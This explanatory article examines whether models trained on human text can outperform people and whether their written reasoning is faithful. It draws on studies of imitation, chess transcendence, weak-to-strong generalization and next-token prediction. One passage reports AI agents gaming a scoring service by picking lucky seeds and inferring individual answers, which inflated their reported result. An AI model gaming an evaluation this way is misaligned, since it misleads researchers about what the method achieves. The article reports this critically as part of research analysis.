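# Can AI trained on human data exceed human reasoning, and can it explain its own steps?

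## What is learning offline, and what would count as exceeding people?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are neural networks. These are mathematical functions with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that a training procedure sets from examples. Most of those examples come from text people wrote. Researchers disagree about whether a system trained this way can reason better than the people it learned from, or hold knowledge that none of them had. They also disagree about whether the step-by-step solutions these systems write describe how the systems reached their answers. Both disputes depend on details that the phrase "trained on human data" leaves out.

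### Learning from a record

In supervised learning, someone supplies pairs of an input and its correct output, or label, such as a photograph and the word "cat". *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the network computes an estimate, a formula called the loss measures how far the estimate is from the label, and a correction to the parameters makes the loss slightly smaller next time. Developers then test the network on pairs left out of training. If it does well on the training pairs but badly on the new ones, it has fitted the noise in its examples along with the signal.

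Language models need no hand-made labels. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the label for any stretch of text is the token that follows it. Training a network to assign high probability to that token is called next-token prediction, and the resulting network, before any further training, is called a base model. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over the corpus.

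Suppose a corpus contains the words "The capital of Australia is" ten times. Seven writers continue with "Canberra" and three, mistakenly, with "Sydney". Here is the average loss for three possible models:

| Probabilities the model assigns | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Canberra 0.50, Sydney 0.40, anything else 0.10 | 0.76 |
| Canberra 0.70, Sydney 0.30 | 0.61 |
| Canberra 0.99, Sydney 0.01 | 1.39 |

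The model in the bottom row is closest to the truth about Australia and has the worst loss. Cross-entropy is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the corpus, mistakes included. (What comes out in use is a separate matter. At a low temperature, a setting that concentrates choices on the most probable output, even the middle model answers "Canberra" nearly every time.)

Imitation learning applies the same procedure to choices. The learner gets a record of situations and the action an expert took in each, and has to reproduce the expert's way of acting. The simplest form, behavioural cloning, is supervised learning with the expert's action as the label. Next-token training on human text fits this description quite well, with the text so far as the situation and the next token as the action. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning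 Era*, say that imitation learning is not generally designed to outperform the expert, though they list methods that aim to do so by adding a further mechanism. They also point out that an imitator may handle much larger problems than its expert could manage in practice, which is one way to exceed the expert without having a better strategy.

### Learning from consequences

Reinforcement learning trains a system with scores instead of correct answers. The system acts, its surroundings return a number (the reward), and training makes well-rewarded actions more likely. Van Duijn and colleagues stress that judging an output is typically easier than producing one. For example, finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but checking that 83 × 97 works takes one multiplication. The system must also explore, because if it repeats whatever first earned a reward,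 it may never find anything better.

In self-play, the learner's environment is a copy of itself. A program plays chess or Go against itself, the result of each game is the reward, and its opponent gets stronger as it does.

Elsewhere the reward may come from a verifier, a procedure that checks whether an answer or proof is correct, such as a unit test for a computer program or a comparison with a known numerical answer. Where no such check exists, developers often use human preferences, or a second network that predicts them. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, warns that such a judge can be "flattered, padded, and fooled". Verifiers do not depend on anyone's taste, but they can also miss errors, as when a test suite fails to catch a bug.

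In offline learning, a system learns from a fixed dataset and cannot act, query or collect anything new. In interactive learning, the system's own actions determine what data and feedback it gets next. Supervised learning and next-token prediction are normally offline. Reinforcement learning is normally interactive, but it can also be done offline, as Sergey Levine and colleagues describe in the tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020). The learner gets a log of past actions and the rewards that followed, and must find a good way of acting from the log alone. Kevin Murphy explains in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that this is difficult because the log does not show what would have happened after an action nobody took, and the learner cannot try it. If no doctor in a set of hospital records ever gave half the usual dose, the learner can predict the effect of half a dose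 but cannot test the prediction.

So offline learning is broader than imitation. If the log includes rewards, a learner can favour choices that went well over those that were merely common, and can learn something from poor performances. The log also doesn't have to come from people. *Learning from the Test* (2026) lists human or other experts, random exploration, hand-written rules and previously trained agents among the possible sources.

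### Whose data is it?

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes one example of a curated human corpus, used to train a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. The corpus holds 5.9 trillion tokens, mostly from web pages, but also from scientific papers, code and encyclopedia articles. The web pages started as 252.6 billion documents. Filtering for spam, length, repetition and language cut them to about 38.8 billion, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. A quality classifier then helped decide which pages to drop and which to repeat, up to seven times. People wrote these pages for their own reasons, and nothing the model does in training changes what the next page contains.

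In the robot-control experiment in *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (2026), Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, makes eight attempts at each of 16 tasks per round. Training favours the attempts that scored better than others at the same task. The developers used no demonstrations. All the training data in this stage comes from the model's own actions, so a better model would have produced different data. But the model could already read instructions, write code and interpret images before the experiment began.

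Much real training data falls between these two. Scientific papers are written by people, but the yield reported in a chemistry paper was measured in an experiment, and the chemist may have expected a different result. A corpus with millions of such papers contains many answers that no person could have worked out by thinking alone. However, the learner cannot run the similar experiments that the chemist skipped.

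Other datasets consist of text that models wrote. *It's All Training* (2026), from the company PleIAs and several universities, describes a corpus of almost 80 billion tokens that language models generated from 58,698 Wikipedia articles. The facts come mostly from Wikipedia, but the wording is the models' own. For the arithmetic problems, the developers took about 3,000 templates, put in new numbers and recomputed the solutions symbolically, so neither people nor a language model supplied those answers. For *DRTriton* (2026), the developers had DeepSeek-R1 or GPT-5.2 write short programs for graphics chips, kept only the 2,026 that passed every machine check, and trained a model on those by imitation learning.

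Labels can also come from a chess engine, a program that searches ahead from a position and scores it. Researchers can take positions from human games, have the engine score each one, and train a network to predict those scores, which are the engine's judgements rather than human ones.

All of this counts as offline learning for the final model, because the acting happened earlier, in the laboratory, in the engine's search or in another model's training. Whether it counts as learning "from people" is partly a matter of definition, but the definition affects whether AI trained on human data can be said to exceed human reasoning. People who disagree about what human data can yield are sometimes just classifying these cases differently.

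### How a reasoning model is built

A reasoning model writes intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before its answer. Olmo 3 Think, the reasoning version of Olmo 3, is a useful example because its developers released the data for every stage of training, though it is small by the standards of late 2026. The leading laboratories keep their training recipes private, but *It's All Training* reports that many of them now build internal datasets starting from their best models.

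The developers first trained the 32-billion-parameter version on 5.5 trillion tokens of the corpus described above, then on another 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering. They label about 57 per cent of the second batch synthetic. This batch already includes chains of thought from other models.

The next stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate about 2.25 million worked examples. Many of the questions came from people, some of them from real conversations with chatbots, but two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, produced the reasoning for a large share of the examples. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) recounts that DeepSeek-R1 had itself gone through large-scale reinforcement learning. So in the stage of its training that looks most like copying an expert, Olmo is in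 good part copying a model that had learned from its own attempts. A round of preference tuning follows, in which Olmo sees pairs of answers and learns to favour the better one.

The model then practises through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which it attempts problems and earns a reward when a verifier accepts the answer. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) report in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* that Olmo's reasoning models wrote more than 10,000 tokens per attempt on average. For the 32-billion-parameter model, generating these attempts took 87 per cent of the energy used for preference tuning and reinforcement learning together. They count about 97,000 processor-hours for those two stages and 1.12 million for everything before them, so practice is a small part of the whole build.

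Ettinger and colleagues report scores for the 32-billion-parameter model after each stage of training. On the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school pupils, it scored 66.2 per cent after fine-tuning, 70.7 after preference tuning and 72.5 after reinforcement learning. Another 21 days of reinforcement learning raised the score to 78.1. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, the score rose only from 85.3 to 86.4 over the same stages. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning adds new ability or makes the model use its existing ability more reliably, and these scores cannot settle the question.

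The last ingredient is search at run time. A user can let the trained model write for longer, sample a hundred attempts and take the most common answer, or check the attempts with a verifier and keep one that passes. This improves the results, sometimes a great deal, without changing the model's parameters.

"Trained on human data" is a fair description of Olmo 3 after its first 5.5 trillion tokens, but a poor one by the end of training. A striking result from a system like this is therefore weak evidence about what human text alone can teach, unless someone has separated the effects of the training stages.

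### Four standards of exceeding

"Better than people" also needs a definition. For example, a quiz might have ten questions each on chemistry, history and music, and the training data might be the answers of a chemist, a historian and a musician. The chemist gets 20 right, with all ten in chemistry and five in each of the other subjects. The historian gets 18 and the musician 16, each with all ten in their own subject and the rest split evenly between the other two.

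A model that scores 19 has exceeded the average contributor, which is a low bar. A model that scores 21 has exceeded the best contributor, which researchers call transcendence. It could do this by answering like the chemist on chemistry and like the musician on music, which would give it all 30. Picking the right person to follow each time is a real achievement, but every answer would still be one that a contributor already had.

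To exceed all contributors pooled, the model must get something right that every one of them got wrong. Pooling here means picking the contributor with the best answer to each question. A majority vote is much easier to beat, because two confident amateurs can outvote a specialist, and claims to have beaten "the crowd" often refer to the vote. Suppose all three contributors miss a thirty-first question, on geography. A model that answers it correctly has exceeded the pool, even though any geographer could have answered it too.

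A still stricter standard is knowledge that nobody had, rather than knowledge that only the contributors lacked. Taken literally, this standard is also too easy to meet. A pocket computer can multiply random pairs of forty-digit numbers all day, and each product is almost certainly a fact that no person has ever known. The interesting cases are questions that people cared about and had failed to answer. Even then, someone has to show that the answer was not already in the training data, which is feasible when the developers publish that data, as Olmo's did, and mostly guesswork when they do not.

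### Three senses of explaining

A written solution can be a correct derivation, meaning that each step follows and the steps lead to the answer. It can be legible, meaning that a person can follow and check it. It can also be faithful, meaning that it accurately reports the process that produced the answer. People tend to treat these as one property because a good pupil's homework usually has all three.

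The steps someone writes down need not be the ones they used to reach the answer. Suppose Ana has to work out how many sheets of paper 24 pupils need if each needs 25. She sees that 25 is a quarter of 100, so she takes a quarter of 2,400 and gets 600. Her teacher likes to see long multiplication, so she writes 24 × 20 = 480, 24 × 5 = 120, and 480 + 120 = 600. Her written solution is correct and easy to follow, but it doesn't describe how she got the answer.

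Ben works out 24 × 25 by writing 24 × 20 = 460 and 24 × 5 = 140, for a total of 600. His account is easy to read and faithful to how he got the answer. But both products are wrong (they should be 480 and 120), and the total is correct only because the two errors happen to cancel.

Chloe writes 24.5² − 0.5² = 600.25 − 0.25 = 600. These are the steps she used, and they are correct, but most of her classmates could not say why they work. Formal proofs are an extreme case, written in a language such as Lean so that a computer can check every step. The check establishes that a proof is correct regardless of how it was found or whether anyone can read it.

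A marker who looks only at the final number gives all three pupils full marks. RLVR often works the same way. According to *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Quantum Reasoning* (2026), the rewards for DeepSeek-R1 in subjects such as mathematics were based on the final answer and the format of the output, not the reasoning. *Native Reasoning Models* (2026) says this kind of training reinforces any reasoning text that ends in a correct answer, so Ben's page would earn the same reward as Chloe's.

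Imitating written reasoning also does not ensure that a model's chains of thought match what happens inside it. In the Wikipedia-based corpus of *It's All Training*, a model wrote each chain of thought with the source passage in front of it, and the developers inserted simulated markers of uncertainty at decision points. A network trained on this corpus learns what written reasoning looks like from text whose author could look up the answer. Experiments are needed to find out whether the network's own chains of thought match its internal process.

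## Can a model that imitates people outperform them?

In imitation learning, a network is trained only to match its examples, whether or not they are right. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Transcendence* that a model that reproduces its contributors exactly can't outperform the best of them. They also showed that a simple change at run time can make the model better than any of them.

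### Why an exact copy scores the average

Suppose that *k* people answer questions from the same list. Write fᵢ(y | x) for the probability that person *i* gives answer *y* to question *x*, and r(x, y) for the reward that the answer earns. The person's skill, R(fᵢ), is their average reward over the test questions. Now train a model, f̂, on everyone's answers. Transcendence is the case in which

R(f̂) > max R(fᵢ),

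so the model's average reward is higher than the best contributor's. Zhang and colleagues assume an ideal learner, with unlimited data and the ability to represent any function. They also assume that each contributor is equally likely to have answered any given question.

Since cross-entropy favours matching the data's frequencies, the ideal learner's probability for each answer is the average of the contributors' probabilities. Sampling at temperature 1 leaves those probabilities as they are, which amounts to picking a contributor at random for each question and giving that person's answer. Expected reward is linear in the probabilities, meaning that averaging the probabilities also averages the rewards:

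R(f̂) = [R(f₁) + R(f₂) + … + R(fₖ)] / k ≤ max R(fᵢ).

A model that exactly imitates a group of people can't outperform the best of them on average, because its expected score is the average of theirs, and an average can't exceed the largest number in it. In the quiz where the chemist scored 20, the historian 18 and the musician 16, a perfect imitator of all three would average 18.

### Why the most common answer can do better

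Software usually applies a temperature τ by raising each probability to the power 1/τ and rescaling the results to add up to 1. (Zhang and colleagues use a slightly different formula with the same limit as τ approaches 0.) At τ = 0.5 this squares the probabilities, so an answer that was four times as probable as another becomes sixteen times as probable. Near τ = 0, the model almost always gives the most probable answer, which is the one with the most support among the contributors.

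Imagine a chess position with seven plausible moves, one of them right. Each player in the data finds the right move 40 per cent of the time and spreads the errors evenly over the other six moves, 10 per cent each. In a second position, players also find the right move 40 per cent of the time, but 55 per cent of their choices are the same blunder, and the last 5 per cent go evenly to the remaining five moves. Here is how often a perfect imitator would play the right move:

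| Temperature | Scattered errors | Shared blunder |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 35% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 22% |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | 4% |
| approaching 0 | 100% | 0% |

At temperature 1, the model does equally well in both positions. At low temperature, it always plays the right move in the first and blunders in the second, although the players are equally good at both. More games from the same players would not help with the second position, because the blunder would still be their most common move.

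The right answer only needs more support than any single wrong answer, even if it has no majority and is nobody's favourite. Suppose Dev and Erin each find the right move 40 per cent of the time, but otherwise Dev plays a bad rook move and Erin a bad queen move. A low-temperature model of either player alone would play the bad move every time. A model of both would give the right move a probability of 40 per cent and each bad move 30 per cent, so at low temperature it would play the right move.

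A model trained on only one person can outperform that person if their errors are random. Zhang and colleagues consider an expert who picks the best answer most of the time and otherwise chooses at random. At a low enough temperature, a model trained on that expert alone gives the best answer every time. More generally, they prove that a model outperforms its best contributor at sufficiently low temperatures exactly when its most probable answers score higher, on average over the test questions, than that contributor's answers do.

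### What happened with chess players

Zhang and colleagues tested this on games from Lichess, a free chess site, played between January and October 2023. The full collection has about a billion games. They trained networks of 50 million parameters to predict the next character in a written record of the moves, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3". The networks never received the rules, a view of the board or the players' ratings. They trained one model only on games by players rated up to 1000, one up to 1300 and one up to 1500, roughly the site's average. Each model then played 100 games against each of three levels of Stockfish, a chess engine, and lost if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

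The models capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500 at a temperature of 0.001. They exceeded their caps only at low temperatures, though the tests went up to 1.5. The model capped at 1500 did not exceed its cap at any temperature and played at about the level of the players it was trained on.

To find where the gain came from, the researchers also analysed 100 games that the 1000 model played against the weakest Stockfish level. As the temperature fell from 1 to 0.75 to 0.001, the average estimated chance of winning across positions rose from 37.8 to 38.8 to 40.0 per cent. The share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose from 22.6 to 25.1 to 29.6 per cent. The average gain in winning chances was small, about two percentage points, but it was more than five in some positions. This fits the voting explanation, because weak players often play reasonably until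 one serious blunder, and different players blunder at different moments. Zhang and Malach (2024), in a post also titled *Transcendence*, compare the model to a beginner who always plays the move that an auditorium of 1000-rated players shouts loudest.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the 1500 model failed because stronger players tend to make the same mistakes as each other. In their account, a 1000-rated player is something like a 1500-rated player with random lapses, but the same isn't true of a 1500-rated player compared with a 2000-rated one. As evidence, they found that in positions that came up more than 100 times, players' moves varied less as the rating cap rose. This measure is rough, because it leaves out most of the middle game, where nearly every position is unique, and because players can also agree more when more of them are right. The results would also look much the same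 if a network of this size, playing without a board, couldn't get much above 1500. All the networks had 50 million parameters, so the ratings can't separate the two explanations.

The gain itself has a precedent. Zhang and Malach say the idea for the work came from Maia 1, an earlier network of a different design, which learned from players rated 1100 to 1200 and consistently plays at about 1500. (Networks that learn from an engine's scores, as in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, are a separate matter.)

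The votes were rarely literal, because after about move 15 a game has usually reached a position that nobody in the data ever faced. The model must then rely on what players did in similar positions. Still, nothing in the experiment suggests that it found moves the contributors could not have found. It outperformed each of them by avoiding their mistakes. Zhang and colleagues also describe the effect as the removal of errors, and they do not claim it shows that a model can devise solutions beyond a human expert.

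### When contributors know different things

The proof about exact copies assumed that every contributor is equally likely to have written about any question. Real people choose their subjects, and this changes the result. Say a cryptographer and a lawyer each get 90 per cent of questions right in their own field and 30 per cent in the other's. On a test split evenly between the fields, each scores 60 per cent. If each of them wrote 80 per cent of the available text on their own field, an exact copy would score 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 30 = 78 per cent, even at temperature 1.

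Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, call this skill selection, and they call the voting effect skill denoising. For two contributors *a* and *b*, they prove that an exact copy can transcend through selection only if

E[(r_a − r_b)(g_a − g_b)] > 0.

Here r_a is the reward *a* earns on a question, g_a is the probability that a text on that question came from *a*, and E is the average over the test questions. The condition is that people tend to write more about the things they do better than others. A lawyer who writes mostly about law satisfies it, but it fails for a popular myth that believers repeat far more often than specialists correct it.

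To test the modes separately, Abreu and colleagues built an imaginary world. They started with the structure of a real database of facts, with about 25,000 entities, 39 types of relation and 54,500 facts. They then had a language model replace the names with invented ones, so that no pretrained model could have already learned the answers. For example, someone called Glimmerhold died in Galadron Abyss, whose head of government is Morrathis Voidstrider. Simulated experts each had some true beliefs and some false ones, and wrote short paragraphs about them. The researchers trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on these paragraphs and had it complete sentences such as "The place of death of Glimmerhold is".

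In the denoising runs, each expert had a fixed chance of knowing each fact and otherwise believed a random falsehood of the same type, such as the wrong country. With 100 experts who each knew 20 per cent of the facts, the model completed over 80 per cent of the sentences correctly. On a typical fact, about 20 experts agreed on the truth, while the other 80 were spread across different wrong answers. At temperature 1, accuracy stayed close to that of a single expert.

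To test selection, Abreu and colleagues divided the facts into 5,000 clusters and gave the experts different specialities. Each expert knew only 1 per cent of the facts in some runs and 10 per cent in others. A setting, α, controlled how strictly experts kept to their subjects. At α = 1, an expert who was right about 90 per cent of one cluster and 1 per cent of another wrote down facts from the first 90 per cent of the time and from the second 1 per cent of the time. At α = 0.8, those figures would be 92 and 21 per cent, so the expert would write much more often about the cluster they mostly got wrong. The model's accuracy rose with α, and with enough experts it came close to perfect.

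A model trained on people who each know 1 per cent of the facts can cover nearly all of them. That is a large gain over any individual, but we would expect the same of an encyclopedia. As in the quiz, selecting among people's answers can at most match what they know collectively.

Combining specialists can also work when the specialists are models. In *Latent-MOPD* (2026), a student with 1.5 billion parameters learned from three specialists of the same size. On five of nine benchmarks across logic, code and mathematics, it beat whichever specialist did best on that benchmark, which is a stricter test than beating the best specialist overall. But the student trained on its own attempts, with guidance from the specialists, so the result doesn't show what a model can learn from a fixed set of examples.

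Variety can also make learning harder if the learner must copy people's methods as well as their answers. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026) describes a test on parity, the task of telling whether a hidden subset of a string of 100 binary digits contains an odd number of ones. When the training examples all included written steps in the same order, the number of examples a network needed to reach 95 per cent accuracy hardly depended on the size of the subset. When the order varied between examples, the number needed grew almost in proportion to the subset's size, though including the steps still helped.

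### Answers that no contributor had

In the third mode, skill generalization, no expert can answer the question. Suppose one expert knows that Glimmerhold died in Galadron Abyss, and another knows who governs Galadron Abyss. Neither can say who governs the place where Glimmerhold died, but a model that learned both facts might be able to.

Abreu and colleagues used a larger model for this test, the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2. They trained it on 6 million paragraphs of single facts, plus 80,000 two-step facts in which both steps belonged to the same expert, to teach it the form of two-step questions. They tested it on about 65,000 two-step questions whose steps belonged to different experts. The model recalled the single facts almost perfectly but answered only 34 per cent of these questions correctly. A model that always named the most common entity of the right type, such as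 the most common head of government, would get 20 per cent right.

Accuracy rose steadily as more two-step examples were added to training. Varying the wording of the single-fact paragraphs raised it from 34 to 37 per cent, but varying the wording of the two-step examples made no difference. The largest improvement, to over 60 per cent, came from having the model write down the intermediate entity before its answer.

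The researchers also give an argument for why a network might combine facts instead of memorizing the examples. The argument treats memory as a lookup table. Memorizing the two-step facts takes one entry for each, while looking up one fact and then the next takes only a table of single facts, plus some fixed overhead for chaining the lookups. If training favours the simpler solution, the model should learn to chain facts once the two-step examples outnumber the single facts by more than that overhead. The experiment had 80,000 two-step examples and 54,500 single facts, so chaining was already simpler unless the overhead was large, yet the model still missed about two-thirds of the questions. Either real networks need a large overhead to chain facts internally, or a lookup table is a poor description of how they store them.

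Abreu and colleagues point out that writing down the intermediate entity turns generalization into selection, because each step is then a fact that some expert knew. This is true of the steps, but no contributor could have given the final answer. By the standard of exceeding all contributors pooled, both the 34 per cent and the 60 per cent include real successes, the only ones in these experiments. These successes are modest, because the two experts could have worked out the answer in a minute by talking to each other, and nobody in the imaginary world had tried and failed to find it. Discoveries made by combining published findings have the same form, but the choice of which facts to combine matters far more. The framework does not cover finding a skill or method that no contributor had, which Abreu and colleagues call skill discovery.

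### A weak teacher and a stronger student

A model can also beat its teacher when there is only one teacher, whose mistakes are systematic. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this at OpenAI as a stand-in for a future problem, in which people will have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. They trained a small model on correct answers to a task and had it label new examples, with its usual mistakes. Then they trained a much larger base model on those labels. For comparison, they trained the same large model on correct labels, which gave a ceiling. Their measure, the performance gap recovered, is

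(student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

If the supervisor scores 60, the student 75 and the ceiling is 90, the student has recovered half the gap.

Students beat their supervisors in nearly every setting. On 22 sets of language questions, the largest students often recovered more than half the gap. On chess puzzles, students recovered close to none of it with the smallest supervisors, but could recover more than 40 per cent when supervisor and student were closer in size. They usually recovered only about 10 per cent in reward modelling, which means predicting which of several chatbot replies people prefer. According to OpenAI's summary of the work, *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), the students even solved some hard problems that the small model had got wrong.

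Voting can't explain this, since the student learned from only one supervisor. Burns and colleagues argue that the large model had already picked up most of the relevant ability in pretraining, and that the labels mainly showed it which task to do. They also note that with unlimited data, a student that simply fits the labels should copy the supervisor perfectly, and the gain should vanish. This agrees with the proof about exact copies, which implies that a copy of a single contributor gets the same score as that contributor. The student does better only because it copies imperfectly and because the supervisor's errors are harder for it to learn than the pattern behind the correct labels.

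Several measurements by Burns and colleagues support this. Larger students reproduced fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones. When the supervisor was much weaker than the student, accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as the student started to learn the supervisor's errors. The researchers also added a term to the loss that strengthens the student's confident predictions, even when those contradict the supervisor's labels. On the language tasks, with the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the recovered share of the performance gap from about 25 to nearly 80 per cent.

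Later theoretical work has made the conditions more precise. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, the student outperforms its teacher by at least the amount they disagree. It also warns against training for too long on weak labels. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) shows that, in a simple statistical model, a student can outperform a teacher with the same capacity and training rule, provided the number of teacher-labelled examples is neither too small nor too large.

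*Trust Functions* (2026) describes the gap between training on a teacher's labels and training on correct ones as persistent in early work, and tries to close it by estimating which of the teacher's labels to believe. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.6. On a task of predicting people's preferences between chatbot replies, with small Qwen models as supervisor and student, the agents recovered 97 per cent of the gap in five days. Two of the researchers had recovered 23 per cent after spending seven days tuning earlier methods.

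However, the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked to a service that scored them against the correct labels. Some used the scores to pick lucky random seeds or work out individual answers. The 97 per cent therefore overstates what a weak teacher's labels can achieve alone, because the agents also got a lot of feedback from the correct labels. Wen and colleagues tried two of the methods on new tasks, and one worked on both mathematics and coding, while the other worked only on mathematics. They also tried one of the agents' best methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, and the model's score rose by half a point, which was within the noise.

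The student model outperforms the small model that labelled its examples, but it had already been trained on a great deal of human writing, probably including questions much like those in the test. Burns and colleagues call this pretraining leakage and say it may make their results too optimistic. If everyone who wrote the pretraining text counts as a contributor, the language results are no evidence that the student outperformed people.

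Burns and colleagues ran one experiment that avoids much of this problem. They took networks pretrained only on unlabeled images and trained them on labels from AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. The networks became much more accurate than AlexNet. Because their pretraining included no labels, what they added to AlexNet's labels came from regularities in the images themselves.

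## Does predicting human text demand more than human ability?

A model that copies its contributors exactly scores no better than they do on average. However, language models are trained to predict text from the words before it, which the people who wrote the text never had to do. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) argued in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that predicting text is harder than writing it, and that training on human text therefore doesn't limit a model to human ability.

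### Why prediction can be harder than writing

One of Yudkowsky's examples is a list in which each line gives the product of two prime numbers, followed by the primes. The writer picks 83 and 97, multiplies them and writes "8051, 83, 97". A model reading from left to right gets 8051 first and has to factor it to predict the primes.

Suppose the writer picks two different two-digit primes at random, out of 210 possible pairs, and always puts the smaller prime before the larger. A model that can multiply and divide but can't factor has to guess the smaller prime from how often each one turns up. Here is the lowest average loss per line it can reach, next to that of a model that can also factor:

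| Order of each line | Can't factor | Can factor |
|---|---|---|
| 83, 97, 8051 | 5.35 | 5.35 |
| 8051, 83, 97 | 8.17 | 5.35 |

No ability can remove the loss of 5.35, which comes from the writer's free choice among 210 pairs. When the product comes first, the model that can't factor loses about 2.8 more on the smaller prime, then gets the larger one by division. Primes this small can be found by trying each in turn. With primes of 300 digits, a laptop can still choose two and multiply them, but no publicly known method would let any existing computer recover them from the product. Yudkowsky concedes that GPT models won't manage large primes either, but he argues that a predictor may need more intelligence than the writer.

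This is consistent with the proof about exact copies, which compares the model's answers with the recorded ones. In the list, the writer "answers" 8051 with 83 every time, so a perfect copy gets the same perfect score. The writer might not have gotten that score if given only the product.

Ordinary text has similar features. Yudkowsky mentions the results sections of scientific papers, where the numbers came from an experiment, and news stories about events that perhaps nobody could have foreseen. People may also revise a passage for hours, while a model has to predict each token in a fixed number of computing steps. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, used the example of a murder mystery, as Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) recount in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*. If a model can predict the name when the text reveals the criminal, he said, it must have worked out who did it. The author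 may have chosen the murderer first and planted the clues afterwards. (A model could also learn to suspect whoever looks least likely, so a correct name is weaker evidence of deduction than a correct factor.)

In Stanford eCorner's *Inside OpenAI* (2023), Sutskever described prediction as the way to "operationalize understanding". In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel the same year, he disputed the claim that next-token prediction can't surpass people. He suggested asking a good enough model what a person with great insight would do. Even if no such person exists, the model might extrapolate from ordinary people, "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree". *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, a commentary, interprets his later remarks as undermining the case that scaling up language models will produce general intelligence.

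One problem with this suggestion is that internet text introduced as the thoughts of a genius is usually not written by one, and the loss rewards predicting what the actual author wrote. Yudkowsky makes a related point about errors, that an actress who can predict your mistakes can act them out without being prone to them herself. Likewise, a model might represent the right capital of Australia and still give "Sydney" a 30 per cent probability. So even a superhuman predictor may need a suitable prompt, a low temperature or further training before it gives superhuman answers.

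### People against models at guessing the next token

*Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) compared people with the models of the time. Sixty people read passages from a collection of web pages and guessed one token at a time, seeing the correct token after each guess. They made 18,530 guesses and were right 29 per cent of the time on average. GPT-3, a 2020 model with 175 billion parameters, was right 56 per cent of the time. GPT-Neo-125M, which is over a thousand times smaller, beat every participant. Practice didn't help much. The seven people who made more than 500 guesses, which took about five hours, scored between 26 and 32 per cent. The gap shrank considerably when the researchers counted only tokens that were whole words, so some of it may arise because people aren't used to how software splits text.

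Nobody can state probabilities for 50,000 tokens, so the researchers estimated people's loss indirectly in a second experiment. They showed 54 people a passage and two possible next tokens, the real one and one generated by GPT-2 small, and asked them to rate how likely each was to be the real one on an 11-point scale. Their estimated loss was worse than that of GPT-2 small, which has 117 million parameters. This result is less certain, because some participants found the scoring hard to understand and people are often bad at stating calibrated odds.

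These small models wrote less coherently than people. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one reasonable continuation, while a predictor has to weigh all the plausible ones. Much of that weighing takes broad knowledge rather than reasoning, such as knowing how common a rare surname is. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) warns that a model can predict text better than people and still plan poorly.

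The experiments show that the training objective still rewards better prediction after a model passes the human level. On another text collection, accuracy rose from 48 per cent for GPT-Neo-125M to 58 per cent for a model with 6 billion parameters. But few tokens in ordinary web text require difficult reasoning, so average accuracy is a poor measure of how well a model predicts the ones that do.

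### Does training find what the loss rewards?

Yudkowsky called it a "naked mathematical truth" that the training task is harder than being an actual human. In the comments on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, one critic objected that this step is invalid because a task has no definite difficulty until someone specifies how well it must be done. Predicting text ranges from easy to very hard as the required accuracy rises from poor to nearly perfect. Another commenter noted that chess and calculating digits of pi also leave room above human ability. Yudkowsky confirmed that he meant only that the task has no ceiling at the human level. A third commenter complained that the title describes what GPT models are, while the argument is only about their training task.

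*Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) also proves that a model reaches the lowest loss by matching the corpus perfectly, but real training stops well short of that. Learning rare abilities also lowers the loss very little. If a corpus had one line of our factor list per billion tokens, learning to factor would lower the average loss by about 0.000000003, and a network with limited capacity would lower it far more by learning common phrases.

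Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, tested the related hope that next-token training produces something close to an ideal learner from evidence. They had 26 language models predict digits in sequences generated by short programs, and compared them with a simple rule that predicts each digit from how often each has appeared so far. An ideal learner that initially gives this rule a weight of one tenth can never fall more than log₂ 10, or 3.32, bits behind it. After 24 digits, the best model was 4.5 bits behind the rule and the median model was 36.5 bits behind. Some of this shortfall may come from the models assigning probability to symbols that never occur in such sequences, but the models were still far from ideal learners on this task.

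The case for a limit comes from Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*. They argue that there are only so many abilities to learn from human text, and that larger models pick up ever narrower and rarer ones. They use a curve fitted to earlier training runs, in which the best achievable loss with C arithmetic operations is

L(C) = 1070 · C^(−0.155) + 1.7.

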